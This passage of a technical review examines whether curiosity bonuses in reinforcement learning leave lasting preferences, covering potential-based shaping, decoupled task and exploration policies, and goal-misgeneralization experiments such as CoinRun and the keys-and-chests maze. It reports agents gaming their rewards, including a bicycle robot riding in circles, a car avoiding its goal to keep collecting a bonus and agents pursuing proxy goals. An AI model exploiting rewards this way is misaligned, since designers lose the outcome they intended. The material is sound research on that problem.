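While the bonus lasts, the policy favours whatever earns it. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) show this in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, using a 40-by-40 grid with a single goal. They started each agent with 20 episodes of a skilled policy's experience, so there was little left to discover. An agent without a bonus soon learned the best policy, but one with a count-based bonus kept exploring. Fading the bonus faster would shorten this period but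 give up the guarantee of near-optimal behaviour. They point out that this guarantee also requires a larger bonus than designers normally use.

### How the bonus outlasts its use

There are at least three routes by which the effects of a bonus can continue after it ends.

One way a temporary bonus can leave a lasting preference is through the value estimates. In its basic form, temporal-difference learning adjusts the estimate for a situation only when the agent experiences it, so the robot has to keep opening doors to learn that opening them is no longer rewarded. Morere and Ramos observe that a bonus for reaching new areas persists in the estimate of Q, so agents explore too much and may get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states. They describe agents whose bonus is shrinking, but the same lag would apply after a bonus had stopped.

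A bonus can also persist through stored experience. Many agents keep a replay buffer, a record of past steps on which they train repeatedly. According to Whitney and colleagues, agents usually calculate the bonus when they take a step, add it to the task reward, and store the sum. Suppose a robot receives a bonus of 1/√N the Nth time it opens a door. The hundredth opening earns 0.1, but the average over all hundred stored openings is 0.186. If the designer now switches the bonus off, the old records still contain it, and training on them can push the door's value back up even if the robot never returns to the door. A buffer that holds a million steps clears only after a million new ones. Designers can avoid this by storing the task reward separately and recalculating the bonus whenever they need it.

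The bonus also affects which situations the agent has data on. If curiosity led the robot to a delivery route through several doors before it had tried the service corridor, it may keep using that route because it has no data on the corridor, even if all its stored values are accurate.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much early data can matter, though in the opposite direction, with a penalty instead of a bonus. An agent had to find an invisible path by trial and error, and each wrong step sent it back. The experimenters then added a penalty of 1/128 of a point per wrong step. This leaves the best policy unchanged, because an agent that knows the path never takes a wrong step. Without a curiosity bonus, all six types of agent ended with a success rate of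 zero, while with either of two bonuses the best two types succeeded 55 to 59 percent of the time. The penalty applied throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that a temporary signal can have lasting effects, but it does show that a small reward or penalty can determine what an agent has the chance to learn.

Not all three routes are sources of an unintended drive. A robot that uses doors because it has never tried the corridor does not value doors for themselves, and would presumably stop using them once they no longer led to parcels. Leftover value is the better candidate, because it can attract the agent to something that has become useless.

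### A worked illustration

In this illustration with invented numbers, an agent repeatedly chooses between a curiosity object and its task, always taking the option with the higher estimated value. A bonus has raised its estimate for the object to 0.9. Its estimate for the task has settled at the correct value, 0.5.

Once the bonus ends, the object gives no reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, each choice of the object now multiplies its value by 0.9. The value falls to 0.81, 0.729, 0.656, 0.590, 0.531 and, after the sixth choice, 0.478. The agent then switches to the task and earns the full task reward, so the designer has no reason to suspect a problem. But the object's value is still 0.478 when it should be zero, and it is no longer being corrected because the agent has stopped choosing the object.

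Now the designer moves the agent to a place where the only alternative to the object is worth 0.3. The agent returns to the object. If it is still learning, it chooses the object five times, until its estimate of the object's value has dropped to 0.282, and forgoes 1.5 points of task reward. If the designer has frozen its learning, it chooses the object every time.

The remaining error depends little on the size of the bonus. If the object had started at 90 instead of 0.9, the agent would have needed 50 choices to give it up, and the value would have ended at 0.464. The agent stops correcting the object's value once it falls just below the value of the task, so a more rewarding task leaves a larger error. Even a weak bonus can leave a lasting error. An object that started at 0.4 would stay at 0.4, because the agent would never choose it after the bonus ended.

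The result depends on the agent being greedy. If it instead picks at random a tenth of the time, it chooses the object on about one step in twenty, and the five further corrections that bring the value below 0.3 take about 100 steps. *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) cites a proof that Q-learning, a standard form of temporal-difference learning, reaches the correct values with probability 1 if random exploration never stops. This kind of leftover preference therefore lasts only if exploration ends too early or learning ends before the values have settled.

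The illustration also assumes that the agent stores a separate value for each option. A neural network computes all its values from shared weights, so training on the task could raise or lower the object's value even if the agent never touches the object.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Some bonuses cannot change which policy is best, however long they last. A reward for moving towards a goal has this property only if it comes with a matching penalty for moving away. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) recounts the case of a bicycle-riding robot that had no such penalty and learned to collect the reward indefinitely by riding in small circles.

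Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Over a path from s_0 to s_N, the discounted total is

F_0 + γF_1 + … + γ^(N−1) F_(N−1) = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s_0) remains, and the agent cannot influence where it starts. Every policy therefore collects the same total, and the best policy for the task is still the best.

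Suppose a hall has potential 0 and a doorway has potential 1, with γ = 0.99. Walking from the hall to the doorway adds 0.99 to the reward. Walking back subtracts 1, which is 0.99 after one step of discounting, so the two cancel.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the task reward may make a bad policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Common curiosity bonuses are not potential-based. For example, a visit-count bonus rewards the robot for entering an unfamiliar room but subtracts nothing when it leaves. Malegaonkar and colleagues note that the two recent bonuses they tested, E3B and NovelD, are also not potential-based and may alter the optimal policy.

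Even a bonus that cancels can leave errors in an agent that has not finished learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents with the same experience, one that received the shaping reward and one that received none but started with Φ(s) added to its initial values for each state s. He proved that the two make identical updates and, under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions, behave identically. Potential-based shaping therefore works like an initial estimate of each state's value. If the agent stops visiting a state before experience has corrected that estimate, part of it remains, as part of the object's value did in the illustration.

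The equivalence also explains why a harmless bonus may fail to guide exploration. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the agent's initial values and the task rewards affect how well potential-based shaping guides exploration. Adding a constant to every potential can make the guidance more effective without changing which states the designer favours.

### Making curiosity cancel

Ng and colleagues' potential depends only on the current state, whereas novelty depends on everything the agent has seen. Many tasks also end, so the term γ^N Φ(s_N) does not vanish, and an agent can gain by choosing where to finish.

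Forbes and colleagues extend the theory to potentials that depend on any variables, provided that the expected value of what remains after the cancellation does not depend on the agent's current action. Their simplest method adds the curiosity bonus as usual, then subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting, on the last step of the episode. The subtraction is delayed because, if it came immediately, the agent would soon learn that curiosity gains it nothing, and the bonus would no longer guide it.

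The method requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent does later, which rules out most versions of empowerment. Forbes and colleagues also concede that the method can temporarily mislead the agent. Because the bonus comes early and the deduction comes late, the agent may overvalue states near the start of an episode and undervalue those near the end. In theory, the agent eventually unlearns this, but Forbes and colleagues prefer to prevent it by subtracting the average bonus at every step, so that neither the early steps nor the last one is systematically better.

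*BAMDP Shaping* objects that information keeps its value after an episode ends, so a bonus for information should not vanish then. It instead proposes a potential φ(h) that depends on the agent's whole training history h, such as the number of different states visited so far. If this potential never falls and has an upper limit, then for any margin ε there is a point in training after which every policy that maximizes the combined reward is within ε of the best possible task return. This is because such a potential must eventually have less than ε left to rise.

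For example, suppose one of 100 levers gives a reward and φ counts the levers the agent has tried. Once the agent has tried all 100, φ cannot increase, so every lever earns the same from φ. In a test with this set-up, the agent settled on the rewarding lever. When it was instead given a bonus for varying its lever pulls, it kept switching between that lever and the others. Prediction error is not a potential of this kind because it can go down as well as up. A designer could replace it with the best accuracy the agent's model has achieved so far on a fixed set of examples.

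*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these guarantees hold in a hard game, Montezuma's Revenge, by trying several methods with random network distillation as the bonus. When the bonus was taken back at the end of the episode, the agent never scored a point, because the amount taken back is adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode becomes a penalty of about 23,000 on the last.

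They also tried the most obvious safeguard, fading the bonus to zero by the halfway point of training. Scores were good at first, dropped quickly as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered. This counts against a simple version of the persistence hypothesis. Agents score in this game by exploring, so a lasting urge to explore should have kept the scores up. But the scores don't show what the agents did instead, and the agents could have kept a narrower attraction that didn't help them score.

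Their method keeps the bonus on and adjusts it only where it would change the agent's ranking of actions. If an action looks worse than the current policy for the task, the method lowers the bonus until the action still looks worse with curiosity included. If the action looks at least as good, the method raises the bonus where necessary to preserve that ranking. A version that phased in these corrections gradually did better than the plain bonus. But the corrections rely on the agent's own estimates of task value, which are least reliable early in training, when curiosity has the most influence.

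### Is a bonus harmless if it depends only on the state?

In an appendix to *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, Malomgré and Simoens (2025) offer a much easier guarantee. They claim that a bonus never changes the optimal policy if it depends only on the agent's state and not on its action. Like Morere and Ramos, they split the value of a policy into a task part and a bonus part. They then argue that the bonus part cannot affect the ranking of policies because it does not depend on actions.

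The second step is wrong, because actions determine which states the agent visits. Suppose a robot can take one of two equally long paths. The left path leads to a task reward of 1. The right path leads to a task reward of 0.8 and passes through a room with a bonus of 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the left path is better for the task, but the bonus raises the right path's total to 1.3, which is higher than the left path's 1. A bonus that depends only on the state can therefore change the optimal policy.

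Malomgré and Simoens themselves give a counterexample on the following page, as a warning about agents that get stuck. Six states stand in a row. The first three and the last give a bonus of 1, and the last also gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, an agent that starts in the first state and goes straight to the end gets a discounted return of about 13.4, while one that moves back and forth among the first three states forever gets 100.

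Something similar happened in a *BAMDP Shaping* experiment where a car had to build up momentum in a valley to reach a goal on a hill. The agent received a bonus that depended only on the car's current distance from the lowest point, and it learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus.

In the main text, Malomgré and Simoens make the narrower claim that the optimal policy is safe if the bonus decays to zero. This is true only because no bonus is then left to change the policy, so it would also hold for a bonus that depended on actions. The claim also does not cover the values the agent learned before the decay was complete.

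### Learning two values instead of one

A more direct remedy is to keep the task and the bonus apart from the beginning. Szita and Lőrincz describe an agent with two value functions, one for each kind of reward, which chooses the action with the highest

Q_task(s, a) + η Q_bonus(s, a)

The agent now stores the two parts of the same sum separately. Setting η to zero switches exploration off immediately, and Q_task may settle even if Q_bonus never does. In the illustration, the object would have a task value of 0 and a bonus value of 0.9. With η at zero, the agent would choose the task at once, and after the move it would choose the alternative worth 0.3, even if its learning were frozen.

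Keeping the two values separate also makes the agent easier to inspect. Morere and Ramos point out that an experimenter can run the agent on either value alone. If the robot opens doors when it follows both values but ignores them when it follows only Q_task, curiosity is causing the door-opening.

But Q_task may still be wrong even when the values are separate. Szita and Lőrincz's algorithm updates both values as if the agent will keep choosing actions by their sum. Q_task therefore estimates how much task reward the agent will earn while exploring, which may be less than it could earn if it stopped exploring.

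A room might contain both the task, worth 0.5, and the curiosity object, worth 0.9 in bonus and nothing in task reward. An exploring agent that enters the room goes to the object, so it learns a task value of 0 for entering. When exploration ends, it will prefer a corridor worth 0.3 to the room, where it could now earn 0.5. Curiosity has left it with an unjustified aversion to the room. Szita and Lőrincz's agent could correct this without going back, because it can recalculate its values from its model of the environment. An agent without a model would have to enter the room again, which it would never do if it acted greedily.

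Whitney and colleagues avoid the problem by training two policies, one on the task reward alone and one on the bonus alone. Both policies together determine the agent's actions during training, but the task policy learns how much task reward its own actions would bring. Whitney and colleagues describe the task policy as unbiased, meaning that it reflects the best current estimate of what to do.

That estimate still depends on the experience the agent has collected, which the curiosity bonus helped determine. If the bonus led the robot through doors and never down the service corridor, Q_task was learned without any data from the corridor, and setting η to zero will not add any.

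## Experiments on agents trained with curiosity bonuses

Experimenters have usually studied curious agents while the curiosity bonus was still on, so their results show what attracts the agents and how much task reward they lose to it, but rarely what remains of the attraction after the bonus ends.

### Curiosity as the only reward

In a large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a juggling simulation and two mazes. In most of these tests, the agents received no task reward. They also weren't shown the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the designer's goal. In some games, an agent can get a high score just by staying alive.

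The bonus was the agent's error in predicting features of the next screen. Agents outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games when the features came from a network trained to infer which action led from one screen to the next, and in 70 percent when the features came from an untrained random network.

Actions that earned the bonus therefore usually raised the score too. In Breakout, for example, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and each hit earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks. Burda and colleagues suspect that game designers arrange their games so that a curious player makes progress. A curious agent could do worse than random play in games that were not arranged this way, perhaps including Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

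OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that a curiosity-driven agent playing Pong against the game's built-in opponent tried to prolong the game rather than win it. When both paddles were curiosity-driven, the rallies eventually grew so long that the game software broke down and began cycling through background colours.

In Bowling, the curious agent did better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. OpenAI thinks the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the agent had learned to bowl for strikes. The difference between pursuing strikes and pursuing the flashing would affect the agent's behavior if someone changed the scoreboard, though nobody reports having tried this.

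Burda and colleagues trained agents on one level of Super Mario Bros. and then let them continue on another. With learned features, the earlier training helped on a new level that looked similar and, less strongly, on one with night-time colours. With random features, it helped only on the similar level. The agents therefore carried over something they had learned from curiosity, but curiosity was still their only reward on the new levels, so the test cannot show whether anything they had learned would have lasted without it.

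### Distraction from a task

The same study tested the effect of a noisy television in a nine-room maze. An agent started in one room and earned a single point for reaching the room farthest away. Agents with only this task reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel.

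A television that could produce endless surprises slowed learning drastically, but in longer runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The curiosity bonus was on throughout, so the delay came from a badly chosen reward rather than from a preference that outlasted the bonus.

An accidental version of the television occurred in Montezuma's Revenge. In the work that introduced random network distillation, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent with a prediction-error bonus, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game was set to occasionally repeat the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one, a common precaution against memorized solutions. Near a doorway, the agent could therefore never predict which room it would be in next, so every crossing earned a bonus. Its average score at the end of training was 400, compared with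 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for one with random network distillation.

Once the agents trained with random network distillation had collected all the task reward they could reliably get, they often settled into repeatedly interacting with things that could kill them. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!. They tentatively suggest that dangerous situations keep producing a bonus because they are hard to get into and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

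The bonus was still on, so it may explain why the agents returned again and again to something nobody wanted them to seek, without any unintended drive. The observation also comes from watching the agents play, with no count of how often they did it and no comparison with agents that had no bonus. It is also unclear whether the habit hurt task performance much, since it began once the agents had run out of task reward they could reliably obtain.

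An informative next step would have been to keep training the agents without the bonus and see whether they left the skulls alone. Further training would have been necessary because the agents had only one policy, trained on both the task and the bonus. They kept separate value estimates for the two, but ignoring the bonus estimate after training would not have changed what that policy did.

### Curiosity in easy games

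Ordinary novelty can distract an agent when the task is easy. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small map where a spot at the top gives the agent one point for every step it spends there. Red dots lie along a corridor at the bottom and move to random new places in each episode, so they keep looking new. Over five training runs, an agent with a random-network bonus pursued the dots and scored lower than an agent with no bonus.

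They then compared the two kinds of agent on 61 Atari games, with at least five training runs for each method and game. Averaged across games, the estimated probability that an agent with the bonus would outscore one without it was 0.49, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52. The effect varied widely by game. The bonus greatly raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge but greatly lowered them in James Bond, where task reward is easy to find.

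The harm does not simply grow with the size of the bonus, however. In James Bond, a large bonus did better than a small one. Chen and colleagues found no single setting that worked well across games, so they devised a method that adjusts the balance during training. It trains one policy on the task reward alone and a second, curious policy on

(1 + α) r_task + r_bonus

The method periodically estimates how much task reward each policy earns. It raises α, which gives the task more weight, if the curious policy earns less than the other policy, and lowers α if it earns more. At α = 0, a point of task reward counts as much as a point of bonus, and at α = 3 it counts four times as much. On the map with the red dots, α fell for about the first half-million steps, levelled off while the agent was discovering the rewarded spot, and rose after about a million steps.

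With this adjustment, the probability of outscoring an agent without a bonus rose to 0.65. The curious policy must match the task reward of a policy that gets no novelty bonus, so the designer can tell early if curiosity is reducing task reward. This check works only in the training environment. A preference that doesn't reduce task reward there would leave the two policies with equal scores and α unchanged, even if it greatly reduced task reward later.

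Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler method in which the bonus shrinks on a fixed schedule. It outperformed the constant bonus overall, as one would expect if most of the distraction fades as the bonus does. But they recorded only scores and did not test the agents in new environments. An agent might have kept a weak preference for novel objects that made no difference in a familiar game.

### Agents with a separate task policy

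If mixing the two rewards causes the problem, a policy that never receives the bonus should avoid it. Whitney and colleagues tested this in their 40-by-40 grid, where the ordinary curious agent kept exploring because it was still receiving the bonus.

Their agent with separate task and exploration policies explored much more of the grid than the ordinary one. But when they tested its task policy alone, they found that it had learned the best route as quickly as an agent without a bonus.

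Whitney and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated robots, with eight training runs per method. They used four standard tasks and a harder version of each, in which rewards were rare and the robot no longer started in convenient positions. Mixing a bonus into a single policy significantly hurt performance in two of the standard tasks and made little difference in the others. In the harder versions, it helped in two and hurt in two. Separate policies did about as well as using no bonus in the standard tasks, and learned much faster in the harder ones.

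They also tested an agent that kept separate value estimates for the two rewards but had a single policy that followed their sum. It never did better than the ordinary curious agent. Keeping the estimates separate evidently helps little while the agent still acts on their sum, although it might make the bonus easier to remove afterwards.

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) separates the policies more completely. The exploration policy receives both the task reward and the curiosity bonus, and it alone chooses the agent's actions during training. The task policy learns from the resulting data using only the task reward.

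One test environment is a grid where the agent moves down a row at every step and can reach the goal only by choosing to go right every time, which incurs a small penalty. The other is a corridor, sometimes with empty cells beyond the goal. In the corridor, the agent must stop and stay at the goal to collect further reward, so the task conflicts with exploring.

The results were mixed. In some tasks, the task policy reached high returns in up to 40 percent fewer episodes than the best ordinary curious agents. In a corridor with the goal 30 cells away, one version had an average return of 0.55 over all of training, while the matching ordinary agent averaged −0.33. But in a 14-by-14 grid, the same version averaged 0.65 and the ordinary agent 0.94. A version with a different learning algorithm did well in the grids but failed in the corridors.

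Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the failures arise when the two policies diverge, because the task policy must then learn from data produced by behaviour quite unlike its own. Penalizing the divergence made the results steadier. Chen and colleagues adapted the method, which keeps the bonus away from the task policy, for Atari and found that it lost nearly all the benefit of curiosity in the games where curiosity helps most.

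In the corridors, most of the ordinary curious agents learned to reach the goal but then moved back and forth between it and the next cell instead of staying put. Some of the task policies did the same, though they had never received a bonus. This movement alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has a drive left over from curiosity, even if it looks like one.

Schäfer and colleagues think the agents rarely discovered the reward for staying, because each step of waiting carries a small penalty. If curiosity contributed to the habit in the task policies, it could only have done so through the experience it produced. Comparing an agent with a bonus to one without would not have revealed this distinction.

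Neither of these studies can show whether a preference persists after its reward stops, because neither removed the bonus from a policy that had learned from it and then observed the policy's behavior. The exploration policies were still receiving a bonus during training, and the task policies had never received one.

### Interests that fade and interests that last

There is some evidence that curious agents stop interacting with things that are no longer novel. Burda and colleagues trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge with random network distillation and no task reward. In their best set-up, four out of five runs reached a score of 6,700 at some point, which requires picking up or using certain objects, but the agents did not keep this up. Burda and colleagues explain that once the interactions become repetitive, the agent no longer has an incentive to continue.

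In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) followed such changes over 100,000 episodes. They trained a simulated humanoid robot and a simulated robot arm with a red and a blue cube, using prediction error as the only reward. They saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes and tested the copies on simple tasks, such as lifting a cube.

In the run that Groth and colleagues describe in detail, the arm at first pushed both cubes around about equally. After roughly 15,000 episodes it began to prefer the red one, at about the time it first learned to keep that cube in the air. They suggest that lifting strengthened the preference, because a cube that can move up and down can be mispredicted in more ways. The cubes were the same size, so the preference probably came from the arm's history. If so, this is an example of learned salience arising from a curiosity bonus.

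The arm's focus on lifting did not last. By 40,000 episodes it was carrying cubes out of its workspace, by 70,000 it was balancing them on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began to move both cubes at once. The humanoid robot went through similar phases. It learned to stand, stumble, balance on one foot and sit down, and then returned to walking.

The agents readily dropped activities that had occupied them for thousands of episodes, which counts against the idea that whatever curiosity rewards becomes a permanent attraction. But they left for activities that now earned a larger bonus, which is different from having the bonus stop altogether. The humanoid robot also went back to balancing after about 70,000 episodes, now with knee bends and stretches. It may have retained part of the skill, or balancing may have become unpredictable again and drawn it back.

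Groth and colleagues say in their introduction that a policy trained for a task keeps only a fraction of the behaviours that curiosity produced, and that further training may overwrite them completely. They add that the policy might also keep a bias towards exploration. These two possibilities are close to the rival predictions about leftover preferences, but their experiments do not show which is correct.

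The experiment tested whether old curious behaviours can help a new learner. A new policy, starting from random settings, had to learn to lift the red cube and could draw on five frozen copies of the curious policy. Copies saved between 10,000 and 30,000 episodes helped about as much as a hand-designed series of easier tasks. Training on the task could not overwrite the frozen copies, so the result shows how useful the behaviours were but not how well they would survive further training.

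### Curiosity that ends when satisfied

Another line of work builds agents whose curiosity has an explicit end. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) point out that people's curiosity often concerns one particular question and stops when they learn the answer. A reader who has finished a mystery does not buy the same book again, but may well return to the bookshop. An ordinary curiosity bonus instead rewards the agent for being in an interesting situation, which encourages it to return to that same situation.

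*Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple agent built on this model. The agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid with no task reward. Whenever it enters the central square, the program picks a random target square near the top and makes the agent "curious" about it. The program does this by giving the agent a temporary set of values, V_curious, which are zero at the target and increasingly negative farther away. These values lead the agent straight to the target. When it arrives, the program sets them all back to zero.

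If the program skipped that last step, the agent should go to its first target and remain there, since no other square would have as high a temporary value and the agent is allowed to stay where it is. With the step in place, it returns to its usual behaviour, which follows a second, lasting set of values, V. The agent updates these using the error

δ = R + γV(s′) − [V(s) + V_curious(s)]

This is the ordinary temporal-difference error with V_curious(s) subtracted. Suppose the agent has just become curious in the central square, where V_curious is −3, and all lasting values are still zero. Then δ = 0 + 0 − (0 − 3) = 3. With a learning rate of 0.01, the lasting value of the central square rises by 0.03, although the agent has received no reward.

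After 30 trials of 5,000 steps each, the central square had the highest lasting value on average, and values rose along a path to it from the bottom of the grid. The target squares had gained little value. The agent also took increasingly direct paths to the centre. Its curiosity about each target had ended as planned, but had given it a lasting preference for the place that triggered that curiosity.

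This result is suggestive for a theory of leftover preferences because the agent's lasting attraction was to the trigger rather than to the targets it was looking for. An experimenter who checked only whether the agent still visited old targets would miss this attraction. But Ady and colleagues wanted this preference and wrote the update rule to produce it, so the result does not show that ordinary training would do the same. The central square also kept triggering curiosity until the end, and the grid contained no task for the visits to interfere with.

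### The missing experiment

A direct test would remove the bonus, change the setting, and compare the agent's choices with those of an agent that never had a bonus. Forbes, Wang and colleagues did part of this in 2025 when they gradually reduced a bonus to zero, but they stayed in the same game and recorded only scores.

The robot arm with two cubes would be a convenient setup for testing this. The task could be to put either cube on a shelf, with the same reward for each. During the first part of training, handling one cube would also earn a curiosity bonus. That cube would be red for half the agents and blue for the rest, so that colour could not explain a preference. The experimenter would then remove the bonus, including any trace of it in stored experience, and continue training on the task alone. Different groups of agents would get different amounts of this further training, with one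 group getting none.

In the test, the formerly rewarded cube would no longer count towards the task, and reaching for it would leave less time to move the other cube. Once the agents had some experience with the new rule, the experimenter would record which cube each agent chose, how much task reward it gave up, and whether it would reach around an obstacle for the useless cube. Running the test with learning switched on and with it frozen would show whether continued learning corrects a preference.

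At least two comparison groups would be necessary:

1. Agents that never had a bonus. If the task is too hard for them to learn unaided, all groups could start with a few skilled episodes, as in the grid experiment by Whitney and colleagues.
2. Agents that learn from the curious agents' records with the bonus removed, as the task policies of Schäfer and colleagues did.

If the curious agents favour the useless cube more than both comparison groups do, the bonus has probably left value attached to the cube. If the agents trained on the curious agents' records favour it just as much, the experience the curious agents collected is the more likely cause. If all the groups behave alike even without further training on the task, the hypothesis would be doubtful, at least for this kind of agent.

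The experiment would need many training runs. When Burda and colleagues repeated one of their Montezuma's Revenge settings with ten runs instead of five, the results differed greatly, probably because they depended so much on chance choices, such as whether an agent went left or right out of the first room. A preference that appeared in one arm out of five could easily have arisen by chance in the same way.

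## Experiments on which goal an agent learns and what it attends to

The best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization used agents trained without a curiosity bonus. Langosco and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels, and usually trained each agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. They added only an entropy bonus to the task reward. This bonus encourages the agent to try more actions by keeping its choices somewhat random, but it doesn't favour any particular object or place.

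An agent can therefore learn a wrong goal without any curiosity bonus, and these experiments don't settle whether a bonus would make that more likely. They do show how a wrong goal appears in behaviour and how much contrary evidence is needed to prevent one.

### The coin, the cheese and the line

The earlier example of an agent that ran past a coin comes from CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin, with enemies and obstacles on the way. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent missed it less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin still had some effect on the agent's behavior.

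They also trained agents on a mixture in which some levels had the coin in a random place. Making 2 percent of the levels like this made the failure much less common, and a higher percentage reduced it further. Because these levels were in the mixture from the start, the result shows that a few counterexamples can stop a wrong goal from forming, but not whether they would remove a goal the agent had already learned. They would have to do that in an agent whose curiosity bonus had just ended.

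In the next game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner. Although the corner no longer gave the cheese's exact location, agents kept relying on it until the region was quite large.

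In a second version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on position. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem. The agent learned the wrong goal only if the designer wanted it to seek lines. In training, an agent that sought yellow things would have earned exactly the same reward as one that sought lines.

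### Keys as a case of learned salience

The agent that gathered useless keys is the closest match to the learned salience hypothesis, because it repeatedly approached the keys and doing so regularly led to reward. By contrast, an agent can ignore a coin at the end of a level and learn to move in one direction.

Temporal-difference learning would give keys a high value in that situation, as it did the ladder in the earlier example. An agent that picks up every key in sight before turning to the chests also loses very little in training. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so delaying a chest by 50 steps lowers its value by only about 5 percent.

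The agent also could not have discovered in training that keys are sometimes useless. In a level with 5 keys and 10 chests, opening a chest uses up one key, so there are always five more closed chests than unused keys. No amount of exploration in such levels would produce a spare key.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same tendency in their own simpler maze. Their usual training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The agents that opened few chests in the test carried more keys, so they could still find objects but were pursuing the wrong ones.

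The agent may instead have learned the rule "if there is a key, fetch it", which was right in every training level, without keys having any attraction beyond that. Langosco and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations. They also tested agents that were no longer learning, so the agents could not learn that the extra keys were worthless. A rat that kept pressing a lever after hundreds of unrewarded presses would have had that chance, so its behavior would be stronger evidence of a learned attraction.

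### What the critic values and what the actor does

The CoinRun agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which is its value function. During training, the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic had estimated, so one might expect the two to end up with the same goal.

Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned to value the place where the agent used to get reward.

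They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been. If the actor had been aiming for that spot, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. So the critic had learned to value the spot beside the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to pursue the coin.

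Value left over from a curiosity bonus may therefore not show up in behaviour. The agent in the earlier illustration chose whatever had the highest stored value, but an actor-critic agent chooses with its actor alone. If the critic still overvalued doors when training ended, the robot might not open any. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could also pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values. Recording the critic's estimates as well as the robot's choices would be useful in the proposed two-cube experiment, because either could still show an effect of the bonus when the other no longer did.

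### Why the agents seemed to prefer yellow

The choice of the yellow gem over the red line looks like a general preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) tested this by training more than 1,000 agents.

The researchers first noticed a flaw in the original comparison. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler five-by-five maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours. Trained agents needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent acting at random needed 96, so competent agents were easy to distinguish from incompetent ones. Most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

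Then they replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the line, although others trained the same way still chose the gem. A fixed preference for colour over shape would not produce this split, since neither the red line nor the green one is yellow.

The explanation is that the network receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid. If it uses the green grid and the background is black, a red line doesn't show up, but a yellow gem is as bright as the yellow line was, so the agent goes to the gem. With a green line and a yellow gem, both show up, and the green line looks just like the line the agent was trained on.

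Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this account on 100 new agents with black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation among agents in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a higher figure and suspect that something else also affects the agents' preferences. For instance, one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

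These agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the mazes that came up in training. Every agent had earned its reward by reaching the same yellow line, so reward history cannot explain why some later went for one object and some for another. In another batch of 512 agents, trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

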